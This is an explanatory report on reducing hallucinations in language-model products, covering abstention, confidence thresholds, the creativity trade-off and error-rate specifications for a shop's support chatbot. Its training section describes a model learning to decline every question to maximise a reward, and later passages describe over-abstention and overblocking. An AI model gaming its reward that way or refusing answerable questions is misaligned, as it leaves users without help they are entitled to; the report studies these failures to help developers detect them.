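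Shorter answers may explain part of the improvement in two of the models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Luna's were about 35% shorter than its predecessor's. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, compared with 43% for an answer with 11 claims. GPT-6 Sol's shorter answers also covered fewer of the details that the graders wanted, which lowered its HealthBench score from 57.0 to 53.2. Astra's answers were as long as before, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

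OpenAI's earlier releases came with more precise figures. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, reduced inaccuracies by 37.3% in conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* then reported that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how often the models still make errors. A 68% fall could take the error rate from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%.

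The system card also includes a more direct test of abstention. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. A shop's chatbot should likewise tell the customer when its document search breaks down, because otherwise it will answer from training data about other shops.

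### Instructions

The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to in the prompt, but the effect depends heavily on the model. Jackson and colleagues told all 36 models they tested to answer only if confident, and 35 still attempted at least 65% of the questions. With this instruction, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Some models respond to instructions about guessing, as GPT-5-mini did when a prompt told it to guess on SimpleQA. An instruction to abstain probably works best on a model its provider has trained to abstain.

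The wording of the instruction matters too. "Answer only if you are confident" requires the model to estimate its own knowledge, while "If the passages give no price, say that the shop will confirm it" only requires it to check whether a price is there, which should be easier. This fits Dilmegani's results, in which several recent models almost never invented a figure missing from the document they were given. The second instruction also gives the chatbot something useful to tell the customer, but the developer has to foresee what information might be missing.

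### Confidence thresholds

A developer can also have software estimate how likely an answer is to be right and replace it with "I don't know" when the estimate is too low. The estimate can come from the model's token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, or a percentage the model gives when asked. The developer can't rely on any of these as a probability without checking it first, especially since reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration, as it did with GPT-4.

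To check, the developer runs the product on questions with known answers and groups the results by the estimate. Suppose 1,000 test questions for the shop's chatbot give these results:

| Confidence group | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| High | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Medium | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
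| Very low | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

With t = 0.5, the chatbot should answer the top three groups. It gives 700 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and withholds 50 answers that would have been right. With t = 0.9, it should answer only the top group. It gives 480 right answers and 20 wrong ones, but withholds 270 right answers, more than a third of those it could have given.

The chatbot is working as intended when it withholds answers in the "high" group. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is not worth giving if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and a developer who sets a high threshold accepts losing most of the answers in that group. Better estimates would reduce the loss by separating the group's 160 right answers from its 40 wrong ones.

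In the experiment where Gemini 3 Pro abstained whenever its two answers disagreed, it lost roughly one correct answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. Abstaining this way is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

### Training

Training changes how readily a model abstains. The provider does most of this training, though a developer with an open-weight model can do some too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI trains its models to recognise when they can't give a reliable answer and to say so.

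In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can ask the model each training question several times and use "I don't know" as the target answer wherever the model is usually wrong. The targets have to match what that particular model knows. Training it to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer teaches it to withhold knowledge, and training it to give answers it doesn't know may teach it to state things it doesn't know.

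In reinforcement learning, a developer can use the penalty rule as the reward, but a weak model may then learn to decline everything. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question in the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth out of 36. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. But training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward, and most of those 36 models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Developers might avoid this problem by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves.

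All the models tested on AA-Omniscience are instructed to abstain when unsure, so the large gap between them suggests that training matters more than prompting. However, the models also differ in size, training data and how much they know, which may explain part of the gap.

### Detecting a model that abstains too often

Common measures of hallucination do not detect over-abstention, which is declining questions the model could have answered well enough. A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and would repeat none of the errors in OpenAI's flagged conversations. Accuracy falls when a model abstains too much, but it also falls when a model knows less, so low accuracy alone does not show the cause.

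A developer can check whether a product abstains too often by collecting the questions it declined, running them again with an instruction to guess, and grading the results. If the share of right answers is above the chosen threshold t, the product is abstaining too often. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and gained only about six correct answers. Its guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, and abstaining was the better policy at any threshold above that. For Gemini 3 Pro, about a third of the answers that the disagreement check suppressed were correct. Using the check makes sense at t = 0.5, but not in a product where a wrong answer does little harm and t is 0.2.

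An average can hide a group of questions that the product should have answered. Suppose the shop's chatbot declines 200 questions in a week, and when its developers force it to answer them, 80 of the answers are right. At 40%, the abstentions look justified. But if 60 of those 80 came from customers asking whether they could still return a mattress after a given number of weeks, the chatbot probably has the 100-night rule and declines because no passage mentions weeks. A line in the prompt allowing it to convert weeks into nights would recover most of the 60. Lowering the threshold for every question would also let through many of the 120 wrong answers.

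## What guardrails cost in creativity

Guardrails can withhold correct answers, and many researchers suspect that they also make a model less creative. The evidence partly supports this suspicion. In experiments, lowering the temperature and supplying documents each slightly reduced the number of original ideas, but one method of checking drafts for errors made most models' output more varied. The effect on creativity seems to depend on whether a guardrail restricts everything the model writes or only its factual claims.

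### What researchers mean by creativity

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty combined with usefulness, so neither a slogan that any competitor could have used nor a string of random letters counts as creative. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* to rate scientific ideas for originality, feasibility and value.

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) uses the psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction between divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, and convergent thinking, which finds a solution that works within the limits of the task. A model can improve at one without improving at the other.

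An invented scene is a hallucination only if someone presents it as real, but some writers treat creativity, randomness and hallucination as nearly the same thing. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, argue that generative models need some hallucination to be useful. When their video model always used the most probable token, its film of a street froze after about a second. When it sampled from the 500 most probable tokens, a pedestrian appeared with a horse and mounted it in the middle of the crossing. This shows that a generator may need randomness, which does not by itself make its output a hallucination.

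Making a chatbot's output less random doesn't guarantee that it's true, and a hallucination can be entirely unoriginal. If a chatbot invents a 30-day return period for a mattress because most shops have one, the answer is both false and commonplace. The slogan "Your alarm clock will hate it" may be a fresh way to sell the same mattress, and it gives the customer no false information.

### The argument for a trade-off

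Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, proposed that hallucinations might be a source of creativity. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* goes further and calls creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds". The argument has three steps:

1. Creative output needs unlikely choices, because the likeliest words are the ones that everybody uses.
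2. Unlikely choices are more often false.
3. Suppressing falsehood therefore suppresses creativity.

It is roughly right that a model has to choose unlikely words to write something unusual from a fixed prompt, but a developer can change the prompt. If the prompt asks for a mattress slogan from an alarm clock's point of view, words that were unlikely become likely, and the model can write something unusual by choosing them.

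Unlikely answers are most reliably false when a question has one right answer, such as someone's birthday, but a request for a slogan has no single right answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* distinguishes uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge from uncertainty that comes from having many good continuations, and says that variety doesn't reduce correctness in the second case. But it argues that models can't tell the two apart, so a fixed temperature affects both. Developers, however, often know which parts of a task are open-ended.

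How much a guardrail limits creativity also depends on how it works. A low temperature suppresses unlikely choices of every kind, whereas a filter that looks up prices affects only prices.

The paper expresses the trade-off as a formula:

A + αC = κ

Here A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But the formula only assumes this trade-off, because it includes no reason for κ to stay fixed when a developer changes the prompt or adds a check.

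### Valid output and full coverage

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a more rigorous version of the conflict, using a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid texts, from a list of candidates and reveals its texts one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a valid text that the adversary hasn't yet shown, and it is never told whether it succeeded. The paper proves that some algorithm will eventually produce only valid new texts, even if the list of candidates is infinite. But the paper's algorithm may draw these texts from an ever narrower part of the language.

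Suppose whole numbers stand in for texts, and the language is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some minimum upwards. A generator that always outputs a number higher than any in its examples will never be wrong, but it will never produce the lower numbers. To cover the language of all whole numbers, it must at some point go below the lowest number in its examples. Those examples would also fit a language that starts at that lowest number, in which case anything below it would be invalid. More examples can't settle which language is the right one, because any finite set of examples has a lowest number.

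Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that this problem is widespread. They define two requirements, with K for the language, S for the examples seen so far, and supp(G) for the set of texts that the generator can output:

- **Consistency** means that everything the generator can output is valid and new, or supp(G) ⊆ K \ S.
- **Breadth** means that the generator can output every valid text it has not seen, or supp(G) ⊇ K \ S.

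They proved that when examples alone can't identify the language from a list of candidates, no generator in a broad class can reliably avoid invalid texts without missing some valid ones, however many examples it sees. Most interesting lists are of this kind. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time, so it covers language models.

The proof assumes the generator receives only valid examples. If it also receives examples marked as invalid, it can meet both requirements for any countable list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training feedback could serve the same purpose as these invalid examples.

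The theorem does not set a minimum hallucination rate for a product. A text counts as something the generator "can output" even if its probability is one in a trillion, so a model that almost never hallucinates is still inconsistent. Breadth also requires much more than creativity does, because the generator must be able to produce every valid text, including all the dull ones, while a client may only want ten good slogans.

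Later work treats breadth as a matter of degree. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) uses density, roughly the share of the language that the output covers in the long run. Even numbers, for example, have a density of one half among whole numbers. Earlier algorithms could end up with a density of zero, and the paper gives one that stays above zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also lets the generator make errors at a given rate. It proves that for every combination of density and hallucination rate, some list of languages permits that combination but nothing stricter. It leaves open when a generator can gain breadth by hallucinating more. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) was still investigating how broadly an algorithm can generate while guaranteeing that its output will eventually be valid. A developer therefore can't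 use this theory to calculate how much a guardrail will reduce creativity.

### Temperature and original ideas

Experiments give a rough idea of how much guardrails reduce creativity, though most used models that are now old. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) asked four Llama models trivia questions that each had at least three correct answers, and collected 50 answers to every question. They scored hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of correct answers with different meanings. Both scores rose for Llama 3 8B as the temperature increased from 0.6 to 1.

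This result is almost inevitable because the creativity score counts different correct answers. If a question asks for a planet, a model that names Mars, Venus and Saturn scores 3, although naming planets isn't creative. At a temperature of zero, the model would repeat one answer and score at most 1. The score also leaves out wrong answers, so the experiment can't show that hallucinations are themselves creative. He and colleagues also took answers from the models' intermediate layers, and some of these layers balanced variety and accuracy better than the last one, so the relationship between creativity and hallucination isn't fixed even within one model.

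Yang and colleagues used a measure closer to the usual definition. Their test, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields, and each model wrote ten short responses to every task. Language models rated the responses on five-point scales, and people checked the classifications. A response counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. "Highly rated idea" would be a better name, because a response could qualify without containing anything false. "Defective" responses had factual errors, contradictions or serious breaches of scientific principles.

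The table gives the percentage of highly rated ideas, followed by the percentage of defective responses. The strict prompt required factual accuracy, and the looser one encouraged innovation. The temperature was 1 except in the column marked 0.4.

| Model | Strict prompt | Strict prompt, T = 0.4 | Strict prompt with documents | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 12.4 / 1.4 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
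| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | Not available | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 2.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 6.6 / 0.9 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 7.9 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |

Lowering the temperature reduced the number of both highly rated ideas and defective responses in all five models that accepted the setting, by an average of about 12 and nine per 1,000 respectively. This probably does more harm than good in a brainstorming tool, where a person reads every idea and can discard a bad one in seconds, but it could be worthwhile in a product that publishes responses without review.

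The looser prompt produced more highly rated ideas and fewer defective responses in all six models, which the trade-off argument doesn't predict. One possible reason is that speculative responses contain fewer facts to get wrong. However, the average feasibility score fell slightly for every model with the looser prompt. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the temperature. With the strict prompt, DeepSeek-R1 produced about four times as many highly rated ideas as DeepSeek-V3, and fewer defective responses.

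Temperature may also have little effect on novelty. In 2024 Max Peeperkorn and colleagues found that, in stories by a Llama 2 model, temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more closely related to incoherence. Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, asked three small models to invent people with names and birthdays, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Of the 889 people, 68% had the first name John or Jane, and 70% had the surname Doe or Smith. These names dominated at every temperature. If a model gives "John" most of the probability, sampling at a temperature of 1 will still usually produce "John". Evstafev recommends asking explicitly for diversity.

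### Whether hallucinations themselves help

Some researchers have tried to use hallucinations instead of removing them. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, gave seven models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. The models received each molecule as a string of symbols, either alone or with a language model's description, which was often wrong about the molecule's structure.

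In the main results, adding hallucinated descriptions from three sources improved the average score in 12 of 21 pairings of model and source. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, going from worse than guessing (41.7) to slightly better (57.5) on a scale where guessing scores about 50 and a perfect model scores 100. For six of the seven models, factual text from the chemistry database PubChem worked better than hallucinated descriptions from any of the three sources. The comparison somewhat favours PubChem because its text included the compounds' names, which may have helped the models recall facts about them. Still, the study gives developers little reason to prefer false descriptions when true ones are available, and it measured prediction rather than creativity.

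Protein design is a more promising example, which Yang and colleagues cite in support of useful hallucination. Researchers have used neural networks to "hallucinate" proteins that don't exist in nature, then made some of them in the laboratory and found that they were stable. "Hallucinate" has a different meaning here, because the proteins were proposals to be tested and nobody claimed that they already existed.

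### Creativity before and after a guardrail

Banerjee and colleagues tested the trade-off most directly, by measuring creativity with and without three methods for reducing hallucinations:

- **Chain of Verification** has a model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer them, and revise.
- **DoLa** compares the token scores from a model's last layer with those from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose scores have risen.
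- **Retrieval** adds related documents to the prompt.

The researchers used five open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. One test had 199 programming problems and gradually ruled out up to five techniques. It measured novelty as the share of a program's techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. The other test asked three of the models for stories under up to 39 constraints and measured how rarely short word sequences repeated. The table shows the approximate changes relative to the same model without the method.

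| Method | Novelty of programs | Variety of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5%, mostly up | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly slightly down | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, no clear direction | Not tested |

The researchers had expected all three methods to reduce creativity, but only DoLa did so consistently. They suspect that DoLa weakens signals from the early layers, which in their analysis were most closely linked to creative output. When they strengthened these layers instead, novelty rose and the share of working solutions didn't fall.

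Neither measure in the table captures usefulness. A program that fails its tests can still use new techniques, and random words would score very well on the story measure. The researchers measured usefulness separately, by looking for working programs and coherent stories that met the constraints, and found that no method changed it much. Chain of Verification seems to have added some variety without making the output less useful. Why it did so is less certain, because the method also gives the model extra steps to reconsider its answer. The study didn't measure how much each method reduced hallucinations on these tasks.

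Retrieval had almost no effect in the programming test, but it reduced the number of highly rated ideas for every model in HIC-Bench. This may be because the HIC-Bench documents described established science related to the task, which could lead a model towards existing ideas, while many of the documents in the programming test were tutorials with little relevance to the problem. If so, a model writing a slogan might produce a duller one after retrieving the client's old advertisements, but a price list would be unlikely to have that effect.

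### One setting for every task

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that no single configuration suits every task, and that a system built for both creativity and accuracy will be good at neither. This is a good argument against using one setting for everything, but a weaker one against a product that drafts freely in one step and checks facts in another. Many of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting, so developers who use them already have to rely on prompts and checks.

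Separating the steps is harder when the new idea is itself a factual claim. A scientific hypothesis, for example, goes beyond what existing documents support, so a filter that blocks every unsupported statement would block it. The product can instead let the model present the hypothesis as a guess and check only the accompanying claims stated as fact. The filter would then allow "This protein might bind to the virus" but block an invented experiment showing that it does.

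In advertising, it is usually easier to separate what an assistant may invent from what it may not. Suppose a furniture shop wants an assistant to write mattress advertisements. The shop supplies a fact sheet with the price, €499, and the 100-night trial. The brief allows the assistant to invent slogans, jokes and characters, but not prices, awards, test results or customer reviews.

The assistant first writes 20 lines, five each for students, new parents, light sleepers and dog owners, so the variety doesn't depend on temperature. A second model call lists every statement in them that a customer could take as a fact about the mattress. Software then looks up the numbers, and a judge compares the other claims with the fact sheet.

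| Draft | Factual claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your alarm clock will hate it." | None | Passes |
| "Sleep on it. Then sleep on it 99 more times." | A trial of 100 nights | Passes |
| "Dream big for €399." | The price | The software corrects it to €499 |
| "The mattress doctors choose." | A medical endorsement | The assistant replaces the line |
| "The softest landing since the moon." | Probably none | An employee decides |

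Suppose 12 of the 20 lines make no factual claim, five make only true ones, and three make a false one. A filter that requires every line to follow from the fact sheet would block the 12 lines without claims along with the three false ones, leaving the client with five. A filter that checks only factual claims would leave 17, and the assistant could repair or replace the other three. Lowering the temperature could make the 20 lines more alike without correcting the price.

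The developer can further reduce price errors by having the model write a placeholder, which the software replaces with the current price from the shop's database. A simple rule can then reject any draft in which the model wrote a price itself.

Listing the claims is the step most likely to fail. If the second call classifies "The mattress doctors choose" as a joke, no later step will check it against the fact sheet. Claims can also be implicit, as in "Finally, a mattress without nasty chemicals", which suggests that competitors' mattresses contain them. The developer can test this step on old advertisements in which the client's staff have already marked every claim. An employee can also read the few lines the shop decides to publish.

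## What clients and users expect

Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, but a furniture shop that commissions one may expect it to be right every time, just as it expects its till to add up every basket correctly. Shoppers also expect a quick, definite reply to whatever they ask. A guardrail can help a product meet one expectation while making another harder to meet, so the client and the developer have to agree on which ones matter most.

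### Why the expectations clash

A developer can usually reproduce a bug in conventional software, fix it, and write a test that shows it stays fixed. But a language model can answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, and a new line in the prompt that corrects one answer may change others.

Whether a hallucination counts as a fault also depends on the use. Fingscheidt and colleagues point out that people want truth from a search tool but fantasy from a storyteller. Shane Orlick, president of the writing-software company Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" for marketing clients, according to Fortune (2023), because they gave customers ideas they would never have had. A shop that has been happy with such a tool for writing advertisements may be surprised by how much checking the tool's customer support answers need.

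The client may also want a chatbot that answers everything, immediately and in a lively voice. Abstaining leaves some questions unanswered, a filter that has to check the complete answer delays the first word, and strict rules on wording can make the voice duller. In a demonstration, the client sees all of these drawbacks but none of the hallucinations that the guardrails prevented. Commercial pressure also discourages guardrails. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first.

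### What developers report

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied how teams at Microsoft test products built on language models. They interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses, 182 of them about language-model components. One interviewee said the hardest part had been answering "What is a bug?", a question that had caused many arguments. Without a specification, the team had no agreed way to tell a fault from a matter of taste. In the survey, 77% reported putting manual effort into testing, and 66% reported that evaluations by language models were unreliable.

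Some engineers expected a model to pass every test, as ordinary code should. A colleague explained that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable because they showed the system's limits. Developers can therefore disagree about what to expect from a model before the client has seen anything.

About 44% of respondents had tried extensive guardrails, and nearly all of those found them useful. But the guardrails interviewees described were mostly format checks, block lists and filters for harmful content, so the figure is weak evidence of how many teams check for false statements. One interviewee counted the model's training and an instruction to answer politely as two of three guardrails, which Nahar, Kästner and colleagues consider a false sense of security. Another said the team didn't understand how sensitive its guardrails were, and that a user had complained publicly about overblocking.

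Some teams track how often their model apologises, as a sign of low confidence. This rate is a reasonable warning signal, but trying to lower it may discourage the model from abstaining.

For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers who were building AI assistants, 14 at Microsoft and 12 at other companies. The paper first appeared in 2023, when models were much weaker than today's. One engineer ran each test ten times and counted at least seven successes as a pass. A feature that fails one time in five would pass such a test 88% of the time. Another engineer had to stop automating tests because they cost too much, although a colleague put the price of a single test at only one or two cents.

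The engineers had no agreed measure of "good enough", and one team resorted to letter grades. Guardrails were a priority. Some companies required content filters, but these were not always enough, so engineers added their own rules and lists of forbidden phrases. One engineer concluded that "100% is not possible anymore" and that newcomers had to rethink what testing means.

Both studies describe clients only as developers see them. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies users directly. AVA is an assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. It links each claim to a page, and when the reports don't support an answer, it responds "I don't know", gives a reason and suggests other ways to ask. The researchers ran a five-month trial with over 2,200 professionals, 95% of them from outside the World Bank, and interviewed 20 users. The interviewees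 took the "I don't know" responses as information about what AVA covered, and the World Bank's name and the page links helped them decide how far to trust it.

Sustained use was associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. However, most of the researchers worked for the World Bank, and the 2,259 people who registered asked only 3,797 questions, fewer than two each. The results suggest that professionals who need evidence can accept a narrow, cautious tool, but not that the general public would.

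### Whether users notice errors

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers. It treats doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate responses, because a user can doubt an answer and still act on it. Most of the experiments measured only reliance, and few used a real company's chatbot.

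People often miss errors or accept them. Ilkka Kaate and colleagues (2025) had people question an AI-generated persona, an imaginary customer like those companies use in product research. It made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information on, and users accepted more than half of those made-up answers. In an experiment on choosing a car, people who searched with a language model were more satisfied than those who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. A client who judges a chatbot only by customer satisfaction could therefore miss its errors.

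Users tend to trust answers that are long or sound confident. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence more closely. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on answers that opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

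A client may ask for an explanation with every answer, but in a later experiment by Kim's group, explanations increased reliance on incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Source links reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

General warnings do little. In a randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each made people rely less on bad advice in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at choosing which advice to follow. In another study, describing where a system tends to fail worked better.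 For a shop's assistant, "I can't see whether an item is in stock" is therefore likely to work better than "AI can make mistakes".

Marketing can undermine a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes. If a shop advertises its chatbot as an expert adviser, customers may assume that someone has checked the answers.

### Whether users would abandon a cautious chatbot

OpenAI has proposed that models should answer only when they are confident enough. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* describes an objection that the researcher Wei Xing published in The Conversation. Xing estimated that such a model would begin about a third of its responses with "I don't know", and argued that users would probably abandon it. If so, a company that adopted OpenAI's proposal would lose customers to companies whose chatbots guessed.

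In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with prepared AI answers. One group received nine true answers and nine false ones. In the other groups, the system declined to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and rated the whole system at the end.

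The published differences imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals scored far lower:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a reason for refusing clearly helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. These results support Xing's view that people dislike "I don't know". They also suggest that training a model on users' ratings may teach it to guess.

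The ratings of the whole system support the opposite view, because they did not differ significantly between the groups, even when the system declined 22% of the questions. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the customers who complain most about abstentions may also need them most.

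The experiment can't settle whether users would leave. It took about 17 minutes, participants were paid to finish, and none of them needed the answers. The system's refusal rate was also below the one-third that Xing predicted.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* suggests that people might trust a chatbot's other answers more if it admits when it doesn't know something. Participants in the experiment didn't, but they had no reason to, because the refusals replaced true and false answers equally and half of the answers were false in every group. A chatbot that abstains mainly when it would have been wrong gives more reliable answers, and regular users might learn this over time.

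Xing's estimate of one-third also depends on what people ask and what the model can look up. Researcher Erik Velldal told Science Norway that answers had improved mainly because models now use web search and other tools, which should also reduce the need to abstain. Xing's objection is strongest for a general chatbot whose users can switch to a rival in seconds, and weaker for a support chatbot, because a customer can't get an official answer about one company's mattress from another company's product.

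### A specification for a support chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month, and the developer has promised "no hallucinations". Even if one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of a month without an error is 37%, and the chance of a full year without one is about one in 160,000. At one error per million answers, the developer would still have about an 11% chance of breaking the promise within a year. The promise also sets no minimum number of answers, so a chatbot that refused every question would meet it.

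Limits on errors can depend on how the product is used. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues give hypothetical limits for an accounting and consulting firm. For audit work, they suggest fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs, sources for at least 98% of outputs, and corrections within 24 hours. For tax work, they suggest up to five unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs, with a person reviewing flagged outputs within 12 hours. For consulting, they suggest up to ten unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs.

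For the shop, suppose that its documents answer 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly questions. The two kinds of agreement might look like this:

| Term | "No hallucinations" | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | None | At most 1% of the answers given |
| Questions answered | No minimum | At least 90% of those that the documents answer |
| Test before launch | A demonstration | 2,000 answers to real customers' questions, at most 12 of them wrong |
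| Route to a person | None agreed | Staff reply within one working day to any question the chatbot declines |
| Losses | The parties argue after the first error | The client bears losses within the limit or from its own documents; the developer bears those above the limit or from late corrections |

At the minimum level, the chatbot answers 8,100 questions, of which up to 81 may be wrong, and passes 1,900 to staff. At five minutes each, the questions passed to staff take 158 hours a month, or about one full-time job. Using the earlier figures of €2 saved per right answer and €18 lost per wrong one, the right answers save about €16,000 and the wrong ones cost about €1,500. The client needs both limits because a chatbot could meet the limit on wrong answers by declining too many questions, or the minimum number of answers by guessing too often.

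The test allows only 12 errors in 2,000 answers, which is less than 1%, because a worse chatbot could pass by luck. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 79% of the time. With only 500 answers, the client would have to either let more bad chatbots through or allow no more than one error, and under that limit the chatbot with the 0.5% rate would pass just 29% of the time.

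The client should withhold the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise tune the chatbot to them, and repeat the test when the model changes. It should also watch real customers use the chatbot, which can answer every prepared question correctly and still fail customers who leave out necessary details. In a medical study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), three models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%.

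After launch, someone has to check a sample of real conversations each month. For privacy reasons, the engineers in both practitioner studies often couldn't see what users had typed, so the client and the developer should agree in advance on who may read the sample.

A single error limit counts all errors equally, although 81 invented refund promises would do far more harm than 81 wrong sofa colours. For refund periods and prices, the shop can reasonably insist on the same correct answer every time, which stored answers can provide. The model may still select the wrong stored answer, so the display should name the product the answer applies to.

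Shoppers may also find it easier to accept that the chatbot won't answer a question if it can refer them to an employee and tell them when to expect an email.

The agreement on losses binds only the client and the developer. A customer who relies on a false refund rule may still have a claim against the shop, as Air Canada's passenger did against the airline.

### Whether clients should accept an error rate

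Many developers think clients have to accept some errors. No employee answers 10,000 questions without a mistake either, and a client who insists on perfection may end up hiring whichever developer promises the most. This is a good argument when errors are easy to correct and someone is likely to notice them.

Clients accept a product's error rate on behalf of customers who never agreed to it. Lowering that rate may reduce the harm by less than expected. The linguist Emily Bender warned in Fortune that the errors left in better models would probably be more obscure and harder to notice. An employee who reads 100 correct answers in a row may well stop checking for errors.

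The opposing view is that a company should not sell a product for a use in which it can't meet the buyer's expectations. American regulators already enforce a narrower rule against unsupported claims. As Blanchard and colleagues note, the Federal Trade Commission issued a final order against DoNotPay in January 2025, with a $193,000 penalty, for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. The order concerned the company's claims, so it leaves room for selling an imperfect product with an honest description.

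An honest description is enough for the furniture shop, which can compare the cost of 81 wrong answers with the savings, but not for a client that needs an error rate nobody can verify. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot makes fewer than one error per 1,000 answers, a tester must check about 3,000 answers and find none wrong. For fewer than one error per million, the tester must check about three million. If a hospital needs that reliability for medicine doses, the developer could sell it a search tool that opens the official dosing table at the right page, but shouldn't sell it a chatbot that writes the doses.
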